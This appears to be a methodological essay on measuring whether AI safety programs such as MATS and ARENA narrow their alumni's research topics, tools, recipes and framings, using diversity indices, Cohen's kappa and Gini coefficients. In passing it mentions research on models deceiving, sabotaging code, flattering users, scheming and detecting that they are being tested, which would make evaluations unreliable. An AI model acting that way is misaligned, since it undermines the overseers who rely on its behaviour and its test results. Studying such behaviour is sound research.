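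Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure grew earlier and then mostly flattened. Klinger and colleagues concluded that diversity had stagnated and perhaps begun to decline. "Narrowing" is a rather strong word, since the clearest pattern is a plateau.

The robustness checks by Klinger and colleagues are the most worth copying. To test whether the result depended on their definition of AI, they built a different set of papers by following citations. They also tried another topic model, running it twenty times with a random number of topics between 200 and 400. Because 60% of their AI papers were from after 2018 and might have shaped the topics, they also sampled 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. The rise and plateau generally appeared again, with a decline at the end in some versions, though Weitzman's measure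 was less consistent.

They again used equal samples to compare papers with at least one author from a company against the rest. In 30 random draws of 1,000 papers from each group, the company papers were less diverse on average by every measure. The samples needed to be equal because, in a comparison of 188 organisations, those with more papers scored as more diverse on all the measures. A large cohort of alumni would probably look more varied than a small one for the same reason.

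Comparing organisations can also help distinguish convergence within programs from convergence between them. From 2018 to 2020, topic diversity within the typical organisation was roughly flat or rising slightly. Klinger and colleagues pointed out that diversity across the whole field could still stagnate if organisations were all moving into the same topics. Training programs could converge in the same way.

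This finding about AI is dated because the data stop in 2020, before language models came to dominate the field. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers later years but addresses a different question. It analyses 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, dividing AI into five subfields, such as computer vision and natural language processing, and comparing them on twelve indicators of impact, collaboration and authorship.

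Li and colleagues found that the five subfields had become more distinct in structure, although all of them drew more on other disciplines. For instance, collaboration with industry shrank in machine learning, while companies had a strong role in research on the web and information retrieval. This doesn't contradict Klinger and colleagues' findings, because Li and colleagues fixed the five subfields in advance and didn't measure the spread of topics inside them. Computer vision could have narrowed to a handful of problems without affecting their results.

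### What MATS fellows worked on in 2023 and 2024

The most useful published figures on topics at MATS come from fellows' final talks in two consecutive cohorts. In the summer 2023 cohort of 60 fellows, a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability.

A commenter on the review thought these shares were too high and saw signs that MATS was "Goodharting", or optimising for what is easy to measure at the expense of what matters. They thought too many fellows were choosing projects with clear feedback and recognisable results over more speculative and neglected agendas.

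Ryan Kidd disagreed, replying that MATS was mainly a program for prosaic alignment, meaning work on AI systems built with roughly today's methods, so most of the research should be of that kind. He argued that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value. He said MATS supported speculative work mainly as a hedge, and because it might lead to a new paradigm. He listed several unusual agendas in the same cohort, including agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and "cyborgism", which is about humans and language models working closely together. He also said that MATS chose mentors partly based on what funders wanted, and that it was looking for other funders to support more speculative work.

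Someone else asked what the shares would be without any Goodharting. The commenter guessed that each would be about half as large or smaller, especially for evaluations and demonstrations. MATS added that it had turned down only about two of the people who had offered to mentor, so it wasn't keeping out many unconventional mentors.

The two published shares only loosely constrain the effective number of topics. If no project was in both categories, evaluations and interpretability together made up 53% of the total. The effective number would then be 2.7 if all the other projects were on a single topic, and around 6 if each had a topic of its own. If the other projects were spread evenly over five areas, it would be 5.1, and halving the two big shares, as the commenter preferred, would raise it to 6.9. That is a real difference, but both versions are fairly diverse. The true figures are even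 less certain because, as MATS noted, some projects fell under several categories and not every fellow's work was included.

The argument was really about the ideal portfolio, which no measure of diversity can decide, and it concerned only a single cohort.

In the next cohort, which had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, MATS reported that 52% of the talks featured interpretability research and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. The interpretability talks took up the entire first day of the closing symposium. This time MATS itself judged that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented, and it planned to reduce that share in the following cohort and increase evaluations, scalable oversight and control. MATS had come to share the commenter's general concern about balance, but it planned to add evaluations, which the commenter most wanted to cut.

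Mechanistic interpretability went from about 20% of projects to 37% of talks in half a year. This is the closest thing to published evidence of a cohort narrowing its range of topics, but it's weak. With around 60 fellows in each cohort, the change is roughly ten people, and one or two large streams could account for it. The figures also don't show how much of the change came from the choice of mentors.

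Both winter figures describe the same set of talks, but the 52% covers all interpretability, while the summer figure of 20% covers only mechanistic interpretability. Comparing these two percentages would therefore give the misleading impression that the share had more than doubled.

### Publication lag and small cohorts

End-of-program talks show what fellows did under a mentor, but an analyst needs publications to see what they do later. MATS has released publication counts by cohort. In the table below, cohort numbers ending in .0 refer to the main program and those ending in .1 refer to the extension. MATS puts each person only in the latest group they belonged to, so the 6.0 row mostly contains people who didn't go on to the 6.1 extension.

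| Latest MATS group | People | With at least one publication | Share | Median publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 1 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 76% | 1 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 1 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% | 3 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 2 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% | 2 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% | 1 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 0 |

The table covers 382 people, while the tracker has 584 entries, presumably because people who did both the main program and the extension have two entries. Another table in the same analysis lists 13 published fellows in 9.0 instead of 12, and 18 in 7.0 instead of 19. These one-person differences are too small to matter here.

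In every cohort where some fellows did the extension and others didn't, those who did were more likely to have published. They had more time and support, and MATS had chosen them partly on their mentors' recommendations. An analysis of papers will therefore over-represent fellows whose mentors wanted them to continue, and their work may well be the most similar to their mentors'.

The drop in cohort 9 is mostly because its fellows had less time to publish. MATS points out that they had had about six months, compared with about two years for cohort 6. If some kinds of research take longer to write up, this lag would distort the range of topics as well as the number of papers. A behavioural test of a new model might be online within weeks, while a theory paper could take a year or more. A recent cohort would then look narrow because only its quickest projects had appeared. Weighting papers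 by citations would make the distortion worse, since the average was 45.9 citations for group 5.1 and 8.3 for group 8.1.

The usual remedy is to give every cohort the same window, such as the first twelve months after the main program, and leave out any cohort that hasn't had that long. In May 2026, a twelve-month window would have excluded cohorts 8 and 9. Cohort 8 finished its main program in August 2025, so an analyst could now include it.

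A fixed window doesn't remove every effect of timing. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 14% of respondents thought the program had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% thought by more than six. In a comparison with people who never attended, some of the alumni's apparent extra output would just be work that came out sooner.

Small numbers are a more stubborn problem, because a small sample makes a group look less diverse than it is. Rare topics often fail to turn up in it at all, and common ones can take up too much of it by luck. If the true concentration is C and the sample has n papers, the average concentration in the sample will be:

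C + (1 − C) / n

Suppose fellows in every cohort spread evenly over eight topics, so the true effective number is always 8. Cohort 8 has 57 published fellows across its two groups. With one paper each, the formula gives a concentration of 0.14 and an effective number of about 7.1. For cohort 9, with 12 published fellows, the effective number would be about 5.1. Comparing these figures directly would suggest that the program had lost two topics in a single cohort, even though the true number was 8 in both.

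Resampling every cohort to the same size removes this bias from the comparison. Klinger and colleagues did this when they compared company papers with the rest, drawing 1,000 papers from each group. For MATS, an analyst could drop cohort 9 and use 33, the number of published fellows in cohort 5, as the common size. They would draw 33 published fellows at random from each of the other cohorts, calculate the effective number of topics, repeat this a thousand times, and compare the averages. The estimates would still be too low, but by about the same amount for every cohort, so the comparison would be fair.

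Resampling can't make up for a small sample, however. Klinger and colleagues had 1,000 papers in each sample, while a cohort of alumni has a few dozen. With 33 people per cohort and eight equally common topics, two cohorts could easily differ by a whole effective topic by chance. Fellows who work on a project together make this worse, since two people with one paper are closer to one observation than two. Only a large, steady fall in the effective number of topics over several cohorts would stand out. Pooling cohorts into pairs would reduce the noise but leave even fewer points in time to compare.

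Lists of projects avoid some of these problems. MATS published a list of all the research projects from summer 2025, when 98 fellows worked with 57 mentors. Such a list has no publication lag, and it includes fellows who never write a paper. Two readers could draw 60 fellows from this cohort and from each earlier one, then code their projects with the same categories. This would produce the first proper time series of topics at MATS, but it would cover only what fellows do while they have a mentor. To find out whether fellows stay with those topics, the readers would also have to code what each one published over the next year or two.

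## Measuring shared tools and experimental recipes

Sorting papers by topic can miss convergence in how alumni do their research. In an invented example, alumni write 20 papers, with five each on deception by models, sabotage of code, flattery of users and cooperation between AI systems. The effective number of topics is 4. But 16 of the papers use the same recipe, which is to fine-tune an open model to misbehave and test whether a detector flags it. Two other recipes account for two papers each, so the effective number of recipes is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5.

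If detectors turned out to be much better at catching misbehaviour that researchers had planted than misbehaviour that arose by itself, all 16 papers would have the same problem, and readers couldn't see it from a list of their topics.

### Coding the recipe

A reader can summarise most experiments in four entries: the system studied, the intervention (what the researchers did to it), the measurement, and the judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides how to classify each output. The sheet for four of the invented papers might look like this:

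| Topic | System studied | Intervention | Measurement | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Small open chat model | Fine-tune it to lie about one subject | Share of lies a detector flags | A list of true answers |
| Sabotage | Open coding model | Fine-tune it to plant bugs | Share of bugs a detector flags | Automated software tests |
| Flattery | Small open chat model | Fine-tune it to praise bad essays | Share of false praise a detector flags | Another language model |
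| Cooperation | Two commercial models | Change the rules of a bargaining game | How often they reach a deal | The rules of the game |

The papers on deception, sabotage and flattery share one recipe if only the intervention and measurement have to match, but use three if the judge has to match too. If the 16 similar papers were split evenly between two judges, the stricter rule would raise the effective number from 1.5 to 2.9. Analysts should therefore choose the rule before they see the results, and ideally report both a strict and a loose version.

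*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of interpretability tools, used a similar form to record the model architecture, technique and model scale for each source, and whether the code was open. A study of alumni would also need to record what each paper measured and who or what judged the results, because two papers can use the same technique for very different purposes. It would need a category for proofs and conceptual arguments too. Leaving out theorists because they have no "intervention" would make alumni look more uniform than they are.

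As with topics, two people should fill in the sheet independently, but the percentage of papers they agree on can be misleading. If both put about 80% of papers in one category, they will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder assigns the three recipes to 80%, 10% and 10% of the papers, pₑ is 0.66. If they agree on 17 of the 20 papers, pₒ is 0.85, but kappa is only (0.85 − 0.66) / 0.34, or 0.56. Chance agreement rises as papers become more alike, so the raw percentage overstates the coders' reliability most for the cohorts that have converged most.

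At least one coder should probably come from outside the programs, because someone who has spent a year building detectors may see differences between recipes that an outsider would count as the same.

### Finding the tools

Tools are easier to count than recipes because software can search for their names. A study of alumni would want to look for at least these four:

- TransformerLens gives researchers access to a language model's internal activations and lets them edit or remove those activations as the model runs.
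- SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, like those that Karvonen's MATS project tested.
- nnsight also lets researchers read and change a model's internals, and can run the experiment on a remote server if the model is too large for their own computer.
- Inspect runs repeatable, multi-step tests on AI models, then scores the answers and keeps detailed logs.

*Interpreto* (2025), which introduces another interpretability library, lists four tools for reading or changing activations and four for training sparse autoencoders and similar models. So if nearly all alumni used TransformerLens and SAELens, a lack of alternatives wouldn't explain it.

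The simplest method is to search each paper's text for tool names, but this produces false matches. "Inspect" is also an ordinary English verb. *Interpreto* mentions TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens in a survey of related software, so a text search would count it as using all three.

Dependency files, which are stored with a project's code and list the packages it needs, are usually better evidence. They need some cleaning, since people copy old files and leave in packages they no longer use. Some packages are also so common that counting them would make almost everyone look alike. For example, depscope's *transformer-lens*, an entry in an index of software packages, lists 22 dependencies for TransformerLens, including PyTorch and Hugging Face's transformers library, both of which many machine learning projects use. An analyst should drop such packages, much as Klinger and colleagues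 dropped topics made up of generic academic words.

The same library can also change over time. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) explains that TransformerLens rebuilt each model in its own code, which gave all models the same layout but could introduce small numerical differences from the originals. nnsight ran the original code, but layouts varied between models. TransformerLens has since released version 3, which can load more than 9,000 models and keeps their original weights by default. An alumnus who listed TransformerLens in 2023 and another who lists it in 2026 may therefore have used quite different software.

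Models and datasets should have their own columns. *CoCon* (2023) linked papers to the datasets, methods, models and tasks they used on a large scale, by combining the papers' full text with data from Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning research. Two people could do the same by hand for a few hundred alumni papers. They should record papers without public code separately, since researchers at AI companies can't always release their code.

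Some of these tools have published usage counts, but the counts measure different things and none separates alumni from everyone else. TransformerLens has about 19,350 downloads a week, according to depscope, but one person can download a package many times, and a class of ARENA participants adds to the total without writing a paper. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs nnsight experiments on its servers, lists 32 papers that used its resources. The list probably misses some, because NDIF asks researchers to email when they publish one. Its team also has an automated pipeline for finding papers that cite or use nnsight, which a study of alumni could adapt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect's code.

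### A precedent from machine learning datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured something close to tool convergence across machine learning. They examined whether researchers working on the same task, such as face recognition, relied on fewer datasets over time. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers from Papers With Code. These papers used 2,063 datasets across 133 tasks.

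For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use per dataset, then:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

A score of 0 means papers use every dataset equally often, and a score near 1 means almost all use goes to one dataset. The measure is biased in small samples, so it was multiplied by n / (n − 1), and any task with fewer than ten papers in a given year was excluded.

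Dataset use became more concentrated between 2015 and 2020, with the Gini coefficient rising by an estimated 0.113 after controlling for the size and age of each task. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, where its direction depended on how the statistical model was set up. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

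Researchers kept making new datasets. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, but papers used datasets from other tasks 57.8% of the time. AI safety researchers could likewise release new libraries every month while alumni kept using the same two, so a study should weight tools by use instead of counting how many exist.

A drawback of using the Gini coefficient to study alumni is that it measures inequality and ignores the number of options. Twenty papers split evenly between two recipes score 0, and so do twenty papers with twenty different recipes. In the invented example with 16, 2 and 2 papers, the corrected coefficient is 0.70. If the two papers using one rare recipe switched to the other, the coefficient would fall to 0.60, wrongly suggesting that the group had become less concentrated. The effective number would correctly fall, though only slightly,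 from 1.52 to 1.47.

Koch and colleagues' handling of messy data is easier to carry over. Papers With Code sometimes linked a paper to a dataset just because the dataset's name appeared several times, so the researchers dropped any link where the paper and dataset had no task in common. They also repeated the analysis without some of their cleaning steps and got much the same results.

Koch and colleagues also gave legitimate reasons for concentration. Many researchers need to use a benchmark before they can tell whether it is any good, and some datasets are too expensive for most groups to build.

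### What ARENA teaches, and to whom

If training makes alumni use the same tools, the effect should be easiest to see after a course like ARENA, where everyone does the same exercises.

ARENA kept the same weekly timetable throughout 2026 but changed much of the content. After the January–February course, ARENA finished its largest expansion so far. A new chapter on alignment science has five sets of exercises, each designed to take one or two days:

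- emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways too
- the science of misalignment, or why models misbehave
- methods for interpreting models that reason step by step
- the "psychology" of language models, including which steps in their reasoning matter most
- investigator agents, which are AI systems that probe other models for problems

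ARENA also added activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations), attribution graphs (maps of how a model's internal features lead to an output), reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and AI control.

These additions give participants more methods to choose from. They also turn recent research into standard exercises, so more newcomers may start from the same experiments. Emergent misalignment is particularly relevant because it involves fine-tuning a model and seeing how it misbehaves.

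However, participants don't all take away the same things. In June, some reported that they and others had got through only about half of the interpretability material. Interpretability was the favourite part of the course for 15 of 29 people in the winter but 9 of 26 in June, when 8 preferred reinforcement learning. One person asked ARENA whether it should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because industry priorities were shifting. Others wanted more on red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), scalable oversight and control, so at least some participants didn't think the syllabus covered the whole field.

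ARENA also asked the June group how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone. The average answers were 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, 2.4 for interpretability and 1.3 for evaluations. If these estimates are roughly right, people who wanted to build evaluations could have learned the same skills without the course only slightly later. At least for evaluations, then, ARENA may mostly have helped alumni learn sooner.

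ARENA's curriculum reaches many people who never attend ARENA. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, runs on 14 Saturdays in cities across the Asia-Pacific region. Participants work through selected ARENA sections and finish with a capstone project. For its first round of 2026, TARA planned on roughly 26 participants in each of three clusters of cities, or nearly 80 people in total, more than twice as many as in an ARENA cohort. Six months after TARA's pilot in Melbourne and Sydney, 29% of participants had won places on other competitive fellowships, such as SPAR, so some people have already done ARENA's exercises when they join programs that don't teach them.

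ARENA built its new website partly for other AI safety programs to use, which could make programs more alike. The TransformerLens documentation also recommends ARENA's lessons to beginners as "full of snippets to copy", so ARENA may also have a considerable influence on people who study alone.

Shared lessons can still lead to unusual projects. One participant in TARA's pilot studied a chess-playing model using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations.

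### Twelve weeks and $12,000

Limits on time and money could push fellows towards the same recipes even if nobody taught them those recipes. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow 12 weeks and a compute budget of $12,000. If renting an AI chip costs $3 an hour, that budget covers 4,000 hours, or eight chips running non-stop for about three weeks. This is enough to fine-tune a small open model many times, but far too little to train a large language model from scratch.

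Time may be the tighter limit. In the Anthropic stream, fellows spend about a week trying out projects and begin their assigned one in the second week. MATS expects Empirical track projects to end with something concrete, such as a paper, a set of evaluations or a software tool. One stream on monitoring and scheming divides the 12 weeks into sprints with regular deadlines, and warns fellows not to expect to work on their own research ideas.

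Under those conditions, it makes sense to choose an open model that already works with a familiar library, a behaviour that fine-tuning can produce in a day, and an automated judge. It isn't feasible to follow how people's relationships with a chatbot change over a year, or to train a series of large models on different data to see how their values develop. These projects may be just as valuable, but a fellow who chose one would have little to present at the closing symposium.

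MATS describes its largest track, Empirical, as "defined by its methods rather than any single research agenda", and mentions training, probing, fine-tuning and measuring real models. Finding that fellows in this track all run experiments on language models would therefore only confirm the admissions criteria. A useful study would have to test whether fellows come to use a narrower set of methods within that broad approach.

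The extension loosens both limits, but it is largely for writing up the original project, so a fellow may spend over a year using a recipe they chose with a 12-week deadline in mind.

Recent budget increases make it possible to test how much money affects fellows' choice of experimental recipes. MATS raised the compute allowance to $8,000 a month for the ten-week autumn 2026 program and to as much as $16,000 a month for technical tracks in winter 2027. The winter maximum is about four times the monthly rate in summer 2026, and both programs last 12 weeks. If money was the main constraint, winter projects should involve larger models or more ambitious training. Unchanged recipes would make deadlines, mentors or habit more likely explanations. Better AI coding assistants will complicate the comparison because they also change how much a fellow can do in 12 weeks.

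Researchers outside the programs face similar limits. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic and becoming frustrated with the tools available to independent researchers. According to its documentation, newcomers can tackle many important problems with a small model in an online notebook. *NNsight and NDIF*, the paper that introduced nnsight, surveyed the machine learning literature and found a growing gap in research on the internals of very large models. If budgets explain the similarity, researchers with similar budgets should use similar recipes, whether or not they attended a program.

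### Shared infrastructure or shared method?

Even if every graduate used Inspect, their methods could be very different. The AI Security Institute built it to handle tool use, long conversations and scoring by other models, so it suits many kinds of test. Some people use its ready-made evaluations to measure what models can do. Others, according to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, modify those evaluations to study whether models detect that they are being tested. If models do detect it, the first group's results may be unreliable. Counting which software graduates use would put both groups in the same category.

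Shared infrastructure can still cause shared mistakes. Dumas describes an update to Hugging Face's transformers library that changed the form in which some models returned their activations, causing silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Researchers with quite different methods could all have been affected because they relied on the same code. Counting dependencies is therefore more useful for this kind of risk than counting recipes.

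Libraries can also make people more likely to use particular methods by making them easy. Dumas built nnterp on top of nnsight, and it includes activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. MATS's shard theory stream, which tries to invent "qualitatively new methods", counts steering vectors among its achievements. So a new method that one group of fellows helped to develop can become a standard option for the next.

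It's also hard to credit the programs with the popularity of tools that are widely used elsewhere. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own evaluation software because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, which several governments also use. An ARENA graduate who joins one of these organisations would probably have used Inspect there even without attending ARENA.

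The programs may still have influenced which tools are popular outside them, because their alumni help build and pay for the tools. Dumas lists MATS as an affiliation. Jay Bailey, whom Arcadia Impact hired as technical lead for Inspect Evals, took part in a 2023 MATS cohort. When Inspect Evals needed $50,000 in 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, the MATS alumnus who runs Apollo, offered $10,000 from a grantmaking budget, and Nanda put in $20,000. If alumni build a tool and the rest of the field adopts it, a comparison between alumni and outsiders will show no difference, even though alumni caused the similarity.

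Dates would help show whether teaching a tool leads graduates to use it. An analyst could record when each tool was released, when ARENA began teaching it, and when alumni and other researchers began using it. ARENA's changes in 2026 provide a small natural experiment. The June course covered activation oracles and attribution graphs, which were not on the list of topics for January and February. If the June graduates use them more in their first year of research than the winter graduates did in theirs, and other researchers' use doesn't rise as much over the same period, the course probably had some effect. With 26 people in one group and 29 in the other, only a large difference would be convincing. Winter graduates can also study the new exercises online, which would make any difference smaller.

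## Measuring shared framings of the problem

People can use the same tools for different reasons. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS published the career plans of two people who work on interpretability. One wanted to break neural networks into parts so that interpretability could support agent foundations, which could then support alignment. The other wanted to monitor models' internal reasoning for problems such as deception. A study of topics or tools might put them in the same category even though they frame the problem differently.

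A group shares a framing if its members give similar answers, for similar reasons, to questions on which well-informed people disagree. People who all care about making AI turn out well can still disagree about whether the main danger is a model that deceives its developers or a government that misuses an obedient one. So although mentors in summer 2023 rated MATS fellows' motivation to make AI turn out well at 8.9 out of 10 on average, that rating doesn't show that the fellows shared a framing.

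### Asking the same questions twice

The most direct method is to ask fellows the same questions when they arrive, when they leave and perhaps a year later. They could rank a list of risks, give the year by which they expect AI to do nearly all AI research unaided, and divide 100 points among research agendas by how promising each seems.

If fellows are converging, the spread of their answers will shrink, whether or not the average moves. Suppose six fellows in two streams estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. The table gives invented answers for the start of the program and three possible sets of answers for the end. The standard deviation (SD) is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average.

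| Invented answers (%) | Stream A | Stream B | Average | SD, all six fellows | SD within each stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 30, 50 | 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| End, everyone more worried | 30, 50, 70 | 30, 50, 70 | 50 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| End, everyone closer together | 25, 30, 35 | 25, 30, 35 | 30 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| End, each stream closer together | 10, 15, 20 | 40, 45, 50 | 30 | 15.5 | 4.1 |

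If everyone becomes more worried, the average rises by 20 points but the fellows disagree as much as before. If everyone moves closer together, the average stays at 30, and a report of averages alone would show no effect. If each stream moves toward its own mentor's view, the standard deviation for the whole cohort barely changes, and an analyst could detect the convergence only by recording each fellow's stream.

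Rankings of risks need a different measure, such as how often two fellows agree on which of two risks is worse. An analyst could calculate this across every pair of fellows and every pair of risks. Random rankings would agree about 50% of the time and identical rankings 100%. A rise from 55% to 80% would be convergence, regardless of which risk fellows ranked as worst. For the points that fellows give to agendas, the analyst could use the effective number, as with topics.

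A smaller spread in fellows' answers could also mean that they have learned something. Newcomers who have never thought about timelines will guess, and their guesses will vary widely. One way to check is to ask experienced researchers from many organisations the same questions. If fellows' answers at the end of the program vary less than the experienced researchers' answers, knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the smaller spread.

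The survey should also be confidential, because mentors help decide who gets an extension and fellows may not answer honestly if their mentors can see the answers. A code can link each person's answers over time. MATS has scored applicants on how they rank risks, but those rankings would make a poor baseline because applicants have a reason to give the answers they think selectors want.

### What the programs have asked

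No program appears to have published how much its fellows differed in their beliefs about AI risk before and after the program. Most published figures are averages, and most are about skills, knowledge or career plans.

An early ARENA course came fairly close to asking the right question. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, lists "Improving Inside Views" as one of the course's three goals. An inside view is a judgement that someone has worked out for themselves instead of borrowing it. Participants had reading groups, talks from researchers and projects in which they could test ideas about alignment. The organisers relied on an exit survey to learn participants' views, and they found success hard to measure because there isn't really a "correct" belief. A study of convergence could measure change without one, as long as it also asked the same questions on the first day.

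In the exit survey, one of the most common changes in career plans was more interest in governance. This surprised the organisers, who had set out to produce technical researchers, and it suggests that people don't simply adopt the outlook of the course they take. On the other hand, O'Rourke and McDougall thought mechanistic interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programs like ARENA had produced so much teaching material about it. If they are right, some newcomers may come to see a problem as important because it was the easiest to learn about.

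ARENA now surveys participants at the start and end of each course, so it could add questions about their beliefs with little extra effort. The closest measure in its headline results is participants' confidence that technical AI safety is the right career for them. The average rose from 7.9 to 8.4 out of 10 in ARENA 5.0 and from 8.3 to 8.7 in the course of January and February 2026. With the June 2026 course included, the three starting averages were as much as 0.9 points apart, but the final averages were within 0.3 points of each other. This is weak evidence of convergence, because the scale stops at 10, which leaves confident groups little room to differ, and because people can be equally sure of their careers while disagreeing about almost everything in the field.

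MATS has asked fellows to rate how well they understand the agendas of the major alignment organisations. A score of 10 meant that a fellow could talk to a researcher at any of them and come across as fluent in that organisation's agenda. The average rose by 1.75 points in summer 2023 and by 1.93 the following winter. Fellows can understand an agenda without agreeing with it, so these gains fit with either convergence or divergence. Fellows who understand more agendas have more to choose from, but they may also have learned the same opinions about which are worth pursuing.

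Another weakness of self-ratings is that a "6" can mean different things at the start and end of a program. Two fellows in summer 2023 rated their understanding a point lower at the end than at the start, and MATS suggested that they may have realised how much they didn't know. When ARENA asked its winter 2026 participants to look back at their first survey, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated and accurately judged their skills. Questions answered in concrete units, such as years or percentages, should be less affected by this problem.

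MATS also asked fellows in winter 2023–24 to rate seminars on a scale where 10 meant the talk had significantly changed their research interests or priorities. The average was 6.8. But the scale doesn't show how their priorities changed, so a talk that led all the fellows towards AI control could get the same score as one that led them in different directions.

Attendance figures are better evidence of where shared views might come from. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows went to none of the four discussion sessions in MATS's introductory course, and about 15% went to all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told fellows to treat the course as a low priority. The next winter, the median fellow attended four of seven discussions on AI strategy. If fellows in these cohorts came to think alike, their mentors and peers are more likely causes than the common syllabus.

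### Testimony and interviews

Alumni told MATS about absorbing senior researchers' "world-models" and learning by "osmosis". These comments show that fellows learn a lot from senior people, but not that they come to share a framing, because they could be learning different things from different people. The person who wrote about world-models gave only one example, their understanding of the transformer architecture, which is technical knowledge that most people would want fellows to converge on. Another respondent said that contacts from MATS had helped them form better-developed opinions on many agendas.

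One respondent described the experience as slightly negative overall and felt they might not have a place in the AI safety community. They didn't say whether this had anything to do with their views. But if people with unusual views tend to leave, those who remain will look more alike even if nobody has changed their mind.

Interviews are the best way to find out people's reasons. Two fellows might both put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, one because they expect AI systems to seek power and the other because they expect a war over AI. An interviewer could ask each fellow to describe how a catastrophe would happen, which step their research would prevent, and what evidence would change their mind. Coders who don't know whether an interview took place before or after the program could then list the distinct explanations. If 20 fellows gave twelve explanations between them on arrival and five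 on leaving, that would be good evidence of convergence.

ARENA's staff already analyze open-ended survey answers in a similar way, by looking for recurring themes and counting how many participants mention each. To measure framings, coders would also have to record what each participant thinks about a theme. If 18 of 20 fellows mention deceptive models, all 18 may be worried about them, or half may think the worry is overblown.

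The interviewers should come from outside the program. MATS has acknowledged that fellows can be reluctant to reveal problems to the mentors who evaluate them, and fellows may be just as reluctant to admit doubting a mentor's whole agenda.

### Reading motives from written work

A big advantage of written work over interviews is that much of it already exists. MATS asked alumni for their theory of change in the 2024 survey, and it also has the research plans in which fellows set out a threat model. Two coders could sort the survey answers and plans by how they frame the problem, then compare cohorts. In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni graded the plans against a rubric, and many fellows reused parts of them in grant applications, so the plans partly reflect what fellows thought graders and funders would accept.

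For published papers, coders need categories that go beyond the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings of the word:

- Task reliability means that an AI system does what its users or developers want.
- Social judiciousness means that AI, as people actually use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends.
- Takeover avoidance means that a powerful AI system doesn't pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

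These can conflict. Making a model hallucinate less improves its reliability and may reduce misinformation. But Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover might object, because a more competent model could also be better at scheming. A researcher's opinion of a proposal like this may therefore reveal more about how they frame the problem than their definition of alignment does.

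The three categories would probably be too broad for MATS alumni, most of whom might fall under takeover avoidance. Coders could subdivide that category by how a takeover would happen, as the paper describes it, and by which safeguard the work is meant to support. They would also need an "unstated" category for papers that study a stand-in for the problem in current models without mentioning the problem itself.

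To compare vocabulary on a larger scale, an analyst could use an embedding model to measure how similar each pair of introductions is. If alumni were converging, the average similarity between their introductions would rise. A rise in their similarity to some influential essay would show a shift toward that essay, which could happen without alumni becoming more similar to each other.

AI-assisted writing makes all these text measures harder to trust. Two alumni with opposite views might ask the same language model to polish their introductions and end up with similar phrases and structure. Their similarity score would rise although neither had changed their mind. Comparing alumni with other researchers writing in the same months would help, since both groups use these models. Coding a paper's claims instead of its wording would help more, and so would analyzing recorded talks with unscripted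 questions.

### A precedent from American judges

The best study of how a short course changes professionals' thinking is *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024), which examines the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week economics course that ran from 1976 to 1998. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the course covered subjects such as property rights, regulation and basic statistics.

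Judges who choose to study economics may already be changing their minds, so a simple comparison with other judges would be misleading. But the course had more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s, and it admitted people in the order they applied. Late applicants had to wait for a later session, which made the timing of attendance partly a matter of luck. Ash and colleagues therefore compared judges who had just attended with judges who attended at other times. In simplified form, their model was:

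outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × attended + error

"Attended" is 1 after the judge takes the course and 0 before, so γ is the average change associated with attending. Courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so a change in a judge's opinions was unlikely to come from a change in the cases they heard.

To measure economic language in court opinions, Ash and colleagues began with a list of terms typical of economic analysis of law, such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". These terms were too rare to count directly, so the researchers used word embeddings to find words with related meanings, then calculated how close each opinion was to that vocabulary.

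After the course, judges' opinions moved towards economics by about 0.3 standard deviations, and by about 0.5 in the years before 1987, when the ideas were newer. Their use of statistical language didn't increase and may have decreased, so the judges seem to have picked up the concepts of economics without its quantitative tools.

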